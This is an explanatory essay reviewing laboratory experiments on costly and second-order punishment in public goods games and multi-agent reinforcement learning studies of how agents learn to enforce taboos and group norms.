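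However, these players may have wanted to scare off future punishers. Punishment in the last round can't deter anyone later, so only punishment for its own sake should remain. Perverse punishment fell in the last round of the 20-round experiment, but not in the 10-round one. Some of it seems to have been strategic, though the evidence is inconsistent.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues then ran an experiment with 128 students at Brown University in which players could punish one another for how they had punished. Groups of four played 18 rounds. After every third round, players saw a list of how much each person had taken away from members who contributed less than average, the average or more than average. They could then spend 25 cents of game money to take a dollar away from anyone on the list. The list covered only the player's own group in one version and all 16 people in the session in the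 other. The longer list didn't identify the groups, so someone who wanted revenge couldn't tell which three people might have punished them.

| Who was on the list | Penalty per dollar taken from high contributors | Penalty per dollar taken from low contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | $0.86 | $0.29 |
| Full session | $0.49 | $0.38 |

In the own-group version, people who punished high contributors lost about three times as much per dollar as those who punished low contributors. The difference was much smaller in the full session. Both versions also penalised people for justified punishment, so the second stage was partly a penalty for wrongful punishment and partly a penalty for punishing at all.

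Both motives show in who punished whom. High contributors tended to penalise those who had punished high contributors, and low contributors those who had punished low contributors, especially if they had received such punishment themselves. But in the own-group version, those who punished high contributors still drew about three times as much second-order punishment after the researchers accounted for these grievances. Some players therefore seem to have objected to wrongful punishment even when it hadn't hurt them.

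Players punished less with the penalties in place. In the second half of the game, punishment of the highest contributors took away an average of $0.06 per person per round, compared with $0.20 in the earlier experiments, which had no second stage. In the last round, nobody punished a highest contributor. All other punishment also fell, by about half, from roughly $1.01 to $0.51. The share of punishment that was perverse was also lower, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

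Contributions did not fall despite the drop in punishment. The working paper reports a significant increase in earnings when it pools the versions, but *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) describes the overall gains in contributions and earnings as slight and not significant. Players punished high contributors less, but perverse punishment also occurred in the second stage.

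### People rarely penalise leniency

Players in the Brown experiment could also have enforced Axelrod's metanorm, because the list showed who had not punished anyone. Instead, players who punished received more penalties than players who didn't, regardless of which kind of contributor they had punished. Mathew (2017) observes more generally that laboratory subjects often punish enforcers rather than those who leave enforcement to others.

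Fu, Ji and colleagues, in *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, tested the metanorm more directly by letting people punish others for punishing or for failing to punish. They found no evidence that anyone punished failure to punish, yet versions with these options improved cooperation as much as a version with only one punishment stage. This result is more hopeful than Nikiforakis's because the chance to punish punishers did not destroy cooperation. It also means that cooperation can survive without the penalty for failing to punish, which Axelrod considered important.

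People may expect others to punish only when punishing is part of their role. *When do we punish people who don’t?* (2019) gives the example of a boss who loses her job for failing to discipline employees. Players in an anonymous public goods game have no such role, so not punishing a free rider may not look like neglecting a duty.

An experimenter can also build a penalty for not punishing into the rules. In one part of *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, anyone who contributed but didn't punish had to pay the same fine as a free rider. Such a design can test how people respond to the penalty, but not whether a group would create or enforce it by itself.

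### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

The evidence that people in small-scale societies rarely punish free riders one to one is a serious objection to these experiments. Nikiforakis's result offers a possible explanation. If fear of retaliation reduces punishment in the laboratory, it should do so in a village too, where someone who confronts a neighbour may face retaliation for years. Most laboratory games hide the punisher's identity, so they may reveal a real willingness to punish but exaggerate how often people act on it.

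Some evidence of costly punishment comes from outside the laboratory. Ambrus and Greiner cite research on labour disputes and defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres. If resentful workers punished the company by making worse tyres, drivers who had no part in the dispute bore some of the harm. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite field studies in which some punishment strategies more complex than punishing free riders play an important role.

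Communities also have norms about punishment that short games among strangers lack. Mathew describes widespread metanorms, or norms about punishing, in a natural system where people sanction their peers. Laboratory participants may therefore leave leniency unpunished because they have no shared expectations about who should punish, not because people are generally indifferent to leniency.

Grechenig and colleagues compare their game to international law, where states often have poor information about one another and must impose sanctions themselves. Many treaties require states to share information, and many provide for only weak sanctions or none. In the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence. These rules limit punishment under doubt, as the experiment suggests they should.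 Grechenig and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the rules developed for other reasons.

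## Reinforcement learners enforcing a norm they are given

The students in the laboratory games knew what a contribution was and could punish by typing a number, but reinforcement learners start without either advantage. In the simplest simulations, the researchers write the norm into the software, so the agents only have to learn to enforce it and comply with it.

The founding study of this kind is the berry-foraging simulation, mostly by researchers at DeepMind. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents could learn to enforce a useful taboo, and whether adding a pointless one would help. The article differs in places from the 2020 preprint and from their 2021 conference manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial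 agents*.

### The foraging game

Each population has 12 agents, each with its own neural network. In every episode, eight agents drawn at random spend 1,000 steps in a small grid world, where each can see only the area around itself. The world contains berries of 24 colours, which regrow so quickly that agents hardly compete for food. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by weakening a neighbour, unlike the loners in Rand and Nowak's model, who punished contributors to hold them back.

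A berry is worth 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each further berry earns it only 1 point. The agent can't see that it is poisoned. If it eats a berry every five steps, it has eaten about 20 others by the time the poison acts, and any of them might be the cause. It then earns 60 fewer points over the next 100 steps. The learning algorithm also processes experience in stretches of 100 steps, so the pink berry and its effect never fall in the same stretch. Computer scientists call this a credit assignment problem, because the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a later loss.

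A taboo can make the problem easier by making the loss come sooner. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it can't. Another agent can then punish it with a beam, which removes the mark.

| Action | Agent that acts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 |
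| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |

An agent loses 20 points for using the beam on anyone, but the software gives it 35 points for hitting a marked agent, a net gain of 15. A wrongful punisher therefore loses 20 points, the value of five berries, without any other agent imposing the penalty. Köster and colleagues suggest that this penalty could stand for a second-order sanction that they did not model, one that discourages agents from punishing the unmarked. If so, it is an unusually good one, because it follows every wrongful punishment immediately, never falls on a punisher who was right, and requires no one to notice the mistake. The sanctions that people imposed on one another in the Brown University experiment had none of these qualities.

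Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo, so nobody was marked and punishing always lost points. In the second, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the third, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, with the same mark and the same payoffs for punishing. They trained 15 populations under each of the two conditions with taboos.

### Punishment came before compliance

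The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry when there were one or two taboos, but never without one. After the early part of training, groups with taboos also earned more than groups without them, even though every punishment reduced the group's total.

The first change in behaviour was a fall in wrongful punishment. Untrained agents act at random, so they hit whoever is in front of them. If 30% of the agents within reach are marked, a random hit loses 9.5 points on average, so agents learn to fire less. This early fall doesn't show that they can tell violators from everyone else, because it was fastest in the populations with no taboo, where there were no violators to recognise and the best policy was never to fire.

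Next, agents in the conditions with taboos punished marked agents more and more often. This is better evidence of discrimination because wrongful punishment did not also return to its early level, at least on average across populations. Finally, agents ate fewer taboo berries, so there were fewer violations to punish and the number of correct punishments fell.

The time that agents spent marked fell too, but this could be because they avoided taboo berries or because others punished them sooner. Köster and colleagues therefore also counted the taboo berries that agents ate. Their punishment counts are similarly ambiguous, because they are totals per episode. Comparing the rates at which agents punished marked and unmarked neighbours would require knowing how often each kind was within range.

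Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish effectively, so a second-order sanction that suppresses all punishment early in training could prevent compliance from ever developing. Agents in the populations without taboos quickly stopped using the beam because it only lost them points.

### Practice on a harmless berry

For part of the training, populations with both the useful taboo and a taboo on a harmless berry earned more than populations with only the useful one. This happened even though the second taboo made agents give up safe food and lose points punishing those who ate it.

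Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten equal periods of about 100 million steps and compared the two conditions in each. The populations with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). Because one of ten tests may succeed by luck, researchers usually require stronger evidence from each, and only the results for the fourth and fifth periods meet that standard. The 2021 manuscript lists the same statistics one period earlier, so the timing is uncertain by about a tenth of the training.

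They attribute this to practice at punishing. To enforce any taboo, an agent has to notice a marked neighbour, chase it, aim and fire, so the same skills work for every taboo. Compliance is different because the agent has to learn to avoid each berry colour separately. A second taboo produces more violations early on, which gives agents more practice. Agents then punish poisonous-berry eaters more reliably, and the eaters learn to avoid the berry faster. Later in training, populations with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than populations with one.

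More violations also reduce the average loss from early random hits. If the harmless taboo raises the share of marked agents from 30% to 50%, a random hit loses 2.5 points on average instead of 9.5. A beginner then has less reason to stop using the beam before discovering that hits on marked agents earn points. Köster and colleagues did not test this inference from the payoffs, but it suggests that the harmless taboo may help by keeping agents experimenting as well as by improving their aim.

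If practice is the cause, populations that punish more early on should suffer less poisoning later. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, the correlation between punishment in the first fifth of training and time spent poisoned in the second fifth was −0.79 (*p* = 0.0004). Among the 15 with two taboos, it was −0.39 (*p* = 0.15), which chance could easily produce. The 2021 manuscript gives the two-taboo correlation as −0.5 (*p* = 0.057), and suggests that it was weaker because the second taboo led every population to punish heavily, which left little variation to correlate.

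The measure of early punishment is how often players were punished, apparently whether or not they were marked, so a population could score highly by punishing players wrongly. A further test avoids this problem by examining agents one at a time.

### Testing agents alone in a room

Köster and colleagues saved copies of each agent at 20 points in its training. They placed each copy in a room containing only a berry or another player, and measured how soon it ate the berry or fired at the player. The trial ended after 30 steps if the agent did neither. The agents did not learn during these trials, and no neighbours could influence them.

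Agents from populations with two taboos fired sooner at a marked player and were slower to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished the marked player quickly early in training later avoided the poisonous berry more (correlation −0.86). The correlation was weaker with two taboos (−0.46, *p* = 0.085). These results fit the practice explanation, and the early measure now counts only responses to violators. But the agents came from the same populations as before, so this is not an independent replication. The correlations could also arise because some populations happened to learn everything faster, even if punishing violators and avoiding poison had no effect on each other.

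The main gap concerning wrongful punishment is that the room never contained an unmarked player. It contained either the poisonous berry, the harmless taboo berry, one of four ordinary berries or a marked player. An agent that fired at every player it met would therefore have appeared to enforce the norm very well.

A more direct test of practice would keep a single taboo and change only how often agents see violations, for instance by adding dummy players that are always marked. If populations with dummies learned as fast as those with two taboos, practice would be enough to explain the benefit. Another test would start with agents that already know how to punish, in which case the harmless taboo should bring no benefit.

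An earlier simulation study, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, offers some indirect support for the idea that agents need to encounter violators to learn whom to punish. Its third-party punishers never eliminated unjust punishment. The paper suggests that cooperation rose so fast that agents saw too few defectors for the whole population to learn this.

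### Benefits that faded during training

The harmless taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. After that, agents with two taboos still avoided poison better, but this no longer increased their reward. In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues suggest that maintaining a useless taboo permanently reduces reward, and that agents may have avoided poison clumsily, such as by moving more slowly in general. They say these drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of such rules in the real world. A group that already enforces its norms well would have little reason to add a pointless one for practice.

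The 2020 preprint also reported that the harmless taboo made agents learn to punish violations and comply with taboos more stably as well as faster. Stability could matter for wrongful punishment because agents that have learned to pick out violators might later lose the skill. When agents comply, few of their neighbours are marked, and a network that keeps adjusting its weights can lose a skill it seldom uses. Axelrod's norm had a similar weakness in long simulations, where it made violations so rare that vengefulness drifted downward.

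The 2021 manuscript and the 2022 article dropped the word "stable" from the title and describe the learning as "more robust" instead, on the evidence that agents with two taboos ended up eating fewer taboo berries. Their graphs of learning over time average across populations, which could hide a population that learned to punish accurately and then lost the skill. The speed of learning is therefore the better-supported benefit, and relying on pointless rules to keep enforcement stable would first require plotting each population separately.

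### Pointless rules as a test of whether others will punish

An earlier model gives a different reason why such rules might be useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, define a silly rule as one whose observance has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, though the people who follow it may take it very seriously. Their main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mocked one man who made unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and he did not socialise with the rest of the village.

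In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as the possible victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander has signalled that it will punish, and otherwise breaks it. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets zero either way. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, and they can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. Apart from the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

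Silly rules let members learn how many of the group are punishers without risking a loss. Suppose an agent believes that 60% of the group are punishers, but its evidence is equivalent to having seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. One bystander who doesn't signal lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the agent then expects to lose by being a member. An agent whose belief rests on 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would lower its estimate only to 59%. If nine silly interactions accompany each important one, the unsure agent soon sees ten bystanders. If six of them are punishers, its estimate is still 60% but rests on six times as much evidence.

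Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if signalling is free, the loss from not knowing how many punishers there are shrinks to zero as silly rules are added. Let *d* be the share of interactions under silly rules. The proof considers an agent that watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding whether to stay, of which an average of √(1 − *d*) interactions are important. When *d* rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the number of interactions the agent watches rises from 10 to 100, while the average number of important ones falls from 0.1 to 0.01. As *d* approaches 1, the agent therefore learns almost exactly how many punishers there are at almost no risk. The result requires the silly interactions to be added to the important ones rather than replace them.

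Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 agents with various signalling costs. Some groups had 60% punishers, though their members were unsure of this. When signalling costs were low, about 75% of those groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. In these groups a time step was ten rounds of interaction, enough for each member to expect one important interaction, so they lasted 2,500 rounds. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. Silly rules therefore helped agents stay in sound groups, and they also helped agents leave failing ones. When only 40% were punishers, so that members did better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

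The benefit disappeared when agents were already confident about how many others would punish, and silly rules then only added losses. For example, with 60% punishers, an agent gains 0.2 on average when it is the victim under an important rule. It is the victim half the time, so it gains 0.1 per important interaction. If one interaction in ten is important and a punisher loses 0.02 by signalling in each, it loses 0.2 over the ten, twice what it gains. Without silly rules, it would lose only 0.02.

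These agents know from the start what every rule forbids and how to punish, and lack only information about one another, whereas the foraging agents start without those skills. The two mechanisms could operate together, and both matter most when a group is new or unsettled. But punishers in the 2018 model never accuse an innocent person, so the model leaves out one drawback of extra rules. If a fixed share of judgements were wrong, a group with ten times as many interactions to judge would make ten times as many mistakes.

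### Agents that punish a colour

The foraging agents are good at enforcement, but they do it by responding to a colour. The software detects who has broken a taboo and marks the violator, so a punisher has to learn only that hitting agents of that colour earns points. It doesn't need to know that the target ate a berry, which berry it was, or that the berry was poisonous. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that agents that have not learned about the poison cannot tell the useful taboo from the pointless one, and that agents will learn to punish any behaviour the software rewards them for punishing. They gave agents this reward and did not try to explain how it might arise.

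Köster and colleagues' agents can stabilise a useless rule as readily as a useful one, as moralists can in Boyd and Richerson's model. If the software marked every agent that ate a healthy berry, the others would presumably learn to punish healthy eating. Köster and colleagues conjecture that agents would also punish those who ignored a violation, if the software marked them too. The result would resemble Axelrod's metanorm, but it would show only that agents can respond to the same mark when it is applied for another reason.

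Compliance requires more understanding than enforcement in this game, because agents can't see their own mark and have to connect a punishment with something they ate. In the empty room they avoided the berries that were taboo in their own population, which suggests that they had made this connection. But an agent might know which berries to avoid and still not use that knowledge when it punishes. Researchers could test this by showing an agent one neighbour that eats a taboo berry without changing colour and another that changes colour without eating anything. An agent that follows the norm should punish the first, and an agent that follows the mark should punish the second. Reinforcement learners without a reliable mark, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, have to learn what counts as a violation.

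*NormGym* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell a norm from an irrelevant habit. It took eight norms that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly from watching other agents, and gave those agents an additional habit unrelated to the norm. In some tests they all used the same exit door, and in others they alternated between moving and waiting. The model did as well as before on most of the norms, but worse on two that forbade using a certain door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way. The model was therefore not simply copying the other agents, but an irrelevant habit could still lead it to infer the wrong norm.

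Pointless rules are useful in such tests because a model that follows one must have learned it from the group, not from its training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 arbitrary norms, including one that requires them to say "brimble" instead of "because". The foraging agents start with random networks, so even the sensible taboo is new to them.

### Varying the cost of wrongful punishment

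Köster and colleagues varied the taboos but always deducted 20 points for a wrongful punishment. They argue that penalizing mistakes discourages indiscriminate punishment, and that the high penalty for using the beam keeps agents from punishing too much. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment tests neither. The next step is to keep the gain from a correct punishment at 15 points and vary only the loss from a wrongful one.

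The table's middle column shows how likely a target must be to carry a mark for the payoffs to make hitting it worthwhile. The last column shows the average payoff from a random hit when 30% of agents are marked.

| Loss from hitting an unmarked agent | Certainty needed | Average result of a random hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +4.5 |
| 10 | 40% | −2.5 |
| 20, as in the study | 57% | −9.5 |
| 40 | 73% | −23.5 |
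| 80 | 84% | −51.5 |

With no loss for wrongful punishment, agents have no reason to spare anyone except the time it takes to fire, so wrongful punishment should remain common. A loss of 80 gives them a strong reason to be accurate, but beginners can't yet be accurate and may stop using the beam before they learn that marked agents are worth hitting. Violators would then go unpunished, and the agents would not learn about the poison. The best loss for a trained agent may therefore be too high for an untrained one. If so, a loss that starts low and rises during training should do better than any fixed loss. The harmless taboo might also be more valuable when the loss is high, because it makes early hits more likely to be correct.

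The mark in this game is perfectly reliable, so once agents can see and aim well, even a small loss for wrongful punishment should be enough to protect the innocent. In a more realistic version, the software would sometimes mark an agent that had eaten nothing forbidden. With a higher loss, trained agents would then face the shop guard's problem and have to look for better evidence or let doubtful cases go.

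A penalty that other agents impose would be harder to learn from than a built-in one. The software could, for example, mark anyone who hits an unmarked agent and reward the others for punishing the offender, which they already have the skills to do. But untrained agents fire at random, so many of them would soon be marked. If more than 57% of the agents within reach were marked for any reason, firing at random would become profitable, and the penalty would encourage indiscriminate punishment.

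## Reinforcement learners that must learn what to punish

The foraging agents could punish accurately because the software marked every violator with a colour. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this help in the Classifier Norm Model, where no act counts as a violation at the start. Each agent learns from a public record what its group tends to punish, and receives an internal reward for punishing the same acts.

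### Learning from a public record

An agent can punish whenever another agent is within range of its beam. After every such opportunity, the software shows all the agents what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability *ψ* that an agent in a given situation will fire. If *z* is 1 when the agent fired and 0 when it held fire, training reduces the cross-entropy loss

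−*z* log *ψ* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *ψ*).

This loss is small for good predictions and grows steeply for confident mistakes. If the agent fired, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

The designers give the agent an internal pseudoreward that depends on the classifier. An agent that punishes gains *α* if *ψ* is at least 0.5 and loses *β* otherwise. This loss, which was twice *α* in the main experiments, works as a built-in penalty for wrongful punishment. Not punishing carries no penalty, although an agent that lets a disapproved act pass forgoes *α*. The network that chooses the agent's actions also receives the classifier's verdict, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether punishing will gain *α* or lose *β*.

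Vinitsky and colleagues train the classifier with equal total weight on punished cases and spared cases. Without this weighting, it would almost never give an estimate above 0.5 if agents seldom fire. With it, an act counts as disapproved if agents punish it more often than average. Suppose that half of an agent's neighbours are grey and half are coloured, and that agents fire at 10% of the grey ones and 2% of the coloured ones. A well-trained classifier would give 0.64 for grey neighbours and 0.24 for coloured ones. Firing at a grey neighbour now earns *α*, even though agents had been sparing nine out of ten of them. A slight early tendency can grow into a rule this way, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

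### Two games with several possible norms

In the game Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 sites for red, green and blue berries. Agents can replant any site in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more sites it has. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one. Each agent gets 1 point for a berry of any other colour. The group therefore does best by planting a single colour, but its members prefer different ones, and each would rather eat than plant.

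In the other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples that grow well only if the group cleans up one of two types of pollution much more than the other. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and agents that eat without working tend to turn grey. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and disappears for another 25 steps.

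Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 populations in the berry game and 10 in the cleaning game, and compared them with ordinary reinforcement learners that could also fire the beam. With the classifier, the most common berry colour took up more than half of the field on average, and groups earned more in both games, not counting the pseudorewards. Punishing shots became more frequent in the cleaning game but not in the berry game. In the berry game, agents had more to lose than the ordinary learners did by free-riding or planting the second most common colour, because the difference in punishment rates between these acts and planting the dominant colour was larger.

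The size of the pseudoreward may explain why shots increased in only one game. An approved shot earned 1 point in the cleaning game, as much as an apple, but 0.2 points in the berry game, at most a fifth of the reward for a berry. However, the games differ in many other ways, and Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The norms that emerged were not always the best ones. Some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Even this can be better than having no norm. If all sites were empty and all agents ate equally, a field split evenly among the colours would produce berries worth about 0.16 points per step, compared with 0.37 for an all-blue field and 0.55 for an all-red one. These figures leave out the time agents spend planting and punishing.

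An earlier version of the berry game also showed how agents respond to the risk of wrongful punishment. Once one colour dominated, agents had few berries left to replant, so those that had done their share could turn grey after eating and look like free riders. They became over-careful, learning to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues solved the problem by changing the game so that agents were less likely to turn grey as one colour took over, which made grey better evidence of free riding.

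### Weaker penalties, private records and endless learning

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time, training ten populations in the cleaning game for each change.

| Change | Effect on the group's reward |
|---|---|
| *α* and *β* both set to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still above ordinary learners |
| Each agent learns only from punishments it observes itself | Lower, but still above ordinary learners |
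| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rises early, then collapses |

Making *α* and *β* equal changes how much an agent must gain from freezing a rival to make a disapproved shot worthwhile. With a penalty of 2, the shot has to bring in more than two extra apples, but with a penalty of 0.9, one is enough. The change does not affect how sure an agent must be before it fires, because the agent already knows its classifier's verdict. Reward fell only slightly, which suggests that the model can work with a much weaker penalty for wrongful punishment, at least in this game.

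With private records, each classifier has fewer examples to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that this makes the learned norm noisier.

The collapse is more serious, and to prevent it in the main experiments, the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game. They could not establish why this was necessary, but they suggest two explanations. One is that agents still occasionally fire at random to explore and hit some cooperators, and the classifiers learn from these hits that cooperators deserve punishment. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill it no longer practises. If free riders disappear, the classifier gets no more examples of how to treat them, and free-riding can return.

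The earlier example shows how exploration could do this. Suppose agents still fire at 2% of coloured neighbours and 10% of grey ones, but grey neighbours have fallen from half of the group to 1%. The classifier's estimate for coloured neighbours then rises from 0.24 to 0.49, although agents fire at them no more often than before. If grey neighbours vanish, the estimate reaches 0.5, which counts as disapproval. As with the store detector, accusations become less reliable when there are fewer violations. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but also makes permanent whatever the group disapproved of at the time.

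### When a group punishes everything

Because a violation in this model is whatever the group tends to punish, a group that punishes every act makes no errors by its own standard.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have ten opportunities to punish the other. Three of these follow acts the designer would call violations, and *α* is 1. The table shows the outcome once each classifier has learned the pair's habits.

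| What both agents punish | Pseudoreward for each | Errors by the pair's standard | Difference in punishment rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations only | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All three habits can sustain themselves. If neither agent punishes anything, the first to punish a real violation loses *β*. If both punish everything, each earns the most pseudoreward, and neither can avoid punishment by behaving better. Punishing everything earns more than punishing only violations because agents get no pseudoreward for correctly choosing not to punish. A designer could reward that choice too, which would make the two habits earn the same amount, but the classifiers would still not flag universal punishment as wrong.

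Suppose A stops punishing compliant acts. A gives up 7 points of pseudoreward, and half of all compliant acts in the record are now punished. A classifier trained on the raw record would give 0.5 for these acts, so B would still earn *α* by punishing them. With the equal weighting that Vinitsky and colleagues used, the estimate would fall to 0.35, and B would begin to lose points for punishing compliance. A single agent could then change the pair's norm, but only by giving up pseudoreward and only before the classifiers are frozen.

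In the Coin Game, two agents move around a small grid and collect coins, each of which belongs to one of them. A coin gives its collector 1 point, but if it belongs to the other agent, that agent loses 2. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that agents with the Classifier Norm Model eventually punished every action, pursued pseudorewards instead of coins, and earned very little from the game itself.

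This is a rival team's re-implementation, and it is hard to tell how closely it follows the original. Tang and colleagues cite a different paper for the method, on social sanctions and the division of labour. They don't give the sizes of the pseudorewards or say whether they froze the classifier. The weighting could matter too, since not every act can be punished more often than average. Their result therefore confirms that universal punishment is a danger for agents of this kind, but it doesn't show that the original design would have produced it in the same game.

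### Punishing acts that harm the punisher

In Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, each agent learns which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward and punishes those actions, without relying on the group's opinion.

To do this, the agent trains a detector, a network that assigns a probability to each action the other agent could take. Training favours actions that leave the punisher with a low reward, plus a bonus for spreading the probability over several actions. If training succeeds completely, the probability of action *a* is proportional to

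exp(−*r*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *r*(*a*) is the punisher's reward after that action and *λ* is the weight of the bonus. Suppose the other agent in the Coin Game has five possible moves, one of which takes the punisher's coin. If *λ* is 1, the theft gets a probability of 0.65 and each of the other moves gets 0.09. The agent treats a move as a defection if its probability is above the average, which is 0.2 for five moves. It then divides the move's probability by the highest one to decide how severely to punish, so the theft receives the full penalty.

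In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, the agents gave the full penalty for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing 0.1, 70% for contributing 0.2, and none for contributing everything. The formula's scale is relative, so the most harmful available action always receives the full penalty, even if it would reduce the punisher's reward by only 0.01.

The agent also punishes less often when punishment isn't working. It divides time into windows and counts how often the other agent defects in each. Punishment in a window counts as ineffective if defections remain common and have not fallen since the previous window, or are still close to their long-run average. The probability of punishing the next defection is one minus the share of past windows in which punishment was ineffective. Against an opponent that always defects, this probability falls to one in ten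 by window 11. A defector that keeps defecting for long enough can escape most of its punishment. But the rule also limits the harm to an innocent agent that the detector keeps flagging by mistake, because that agent looks like a defector that never improves.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games, with five training runs each. In the snow game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points but gives everyone 6. In the stag game, agents earn more by hunting stags together than by hunting hares alone. In the foraging game, a few agents can eat a forbidden berry that permanently reduces the value of everyone's other berries. The table shows the group's total reward before deducting punishments.

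| Version | Coin Game | Snow game | Stag game | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Punishes every detected defection | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

When the researchers replaced the trained detector with a random network, the agents could still punish, but they punished arbitrary acts and the benefits disappeared. Removing the adaptive probability of punishing made little difference when opponents could learn, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. But when opponents were programmed never to change, agents without the adaptive rule kept punishing them at a loss to themselves. Among agents that learn, accurate detection therefore mattered far more than knowing when to stop punishing.

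In Tang and colleagues' design, a formula determines whether each agent punishes, and punishing reduces the agent's reward. No agent can leave punishing to the others. Tang and colleagues criticise methods that reward agents for punishing as unrealistic, but their own design avoids the second-order free-rider problem by making punishment automatic. The ordinary learners in their comparison had to learn that punishing was worthwhile.

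Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that their agents learn to contribute in the public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to contribute one token, and the pot is tripled and shared, so an agent loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four fines every non-contributor *δ*, contributing is better when 4*δ* is more than 0.4, so the fine must be above 0.1. This assumes that agents identify every defector and never fine a contributor. If they fined non-contributors 90% of the time and contributors 40% of the time, the difference would be only 50 percentage points, and the fine would have to be above 0.2. In the simulations, agents fully cooperated at fines of 0.3 or more. At 0.2, they did so only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4 by punishing. The proof does not predict this limit, because the punisher's loss is the same whether or not the punisher contributes and so cancels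 out.

The detector tracks the punisher's own losses, which do not always result from violations. An agent that fairly eats a berry the punisher wanted also reduces the punisher's reward. If punishing were an ordinary action, a detector trained this way could flag deserved punishment as a defection and prompt retaliation, like the counter-punishment in Nikiforakis's experiments. The detector would also miss an agent that harmed only a third party. The method therefore works best when whatever hurts one member hurts the whole group, as in the snow game. The Classifier Norm Model can enforce rules that protect someone other than the punisher, as well as rules that protect no one.

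### Punishing partners and strangers

Third parties have no losses to learn from, so they need another reason to punish. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi compared reinforcement learners that could punish their own partners, other agents' partners, or both. Five agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The environment defined punishing a cooperator as unjust but did not mark anyone for punishment. Agents saw how the two players had acted and had to learn from their rewards whom to punish.

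| Act of punishment | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Combined | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes a defector, small bonus | −3 | −3 | −6 | +2 |
| Punishes a defector, large bonus | +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Punishes a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 | −3 |

Cooperating also raised an agent's reputation by one, and defecting lowered it by one. In some versions, agents could choose partners by reputation, and popular agents played more often. Losing reputation thus penalized agents for punishing wrongfully, and being chosen could reward them for punishing justly.

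With the small bonus, no population learned to punish or cooperate, even when agents could choose their partners. Choosing partners by reputation did not give agents enough reason to punish at a loss. This is evidence against a common proposal for solving the second-order free-rider problem, although larger changes in reputation might have worked better.

With the large bonus, all versions learned to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each one 20 times.

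| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest of the three | Highest | Common early on, then almost none |
| A third party | Higher | Middle | Continued |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued, with twice as many opportunities |

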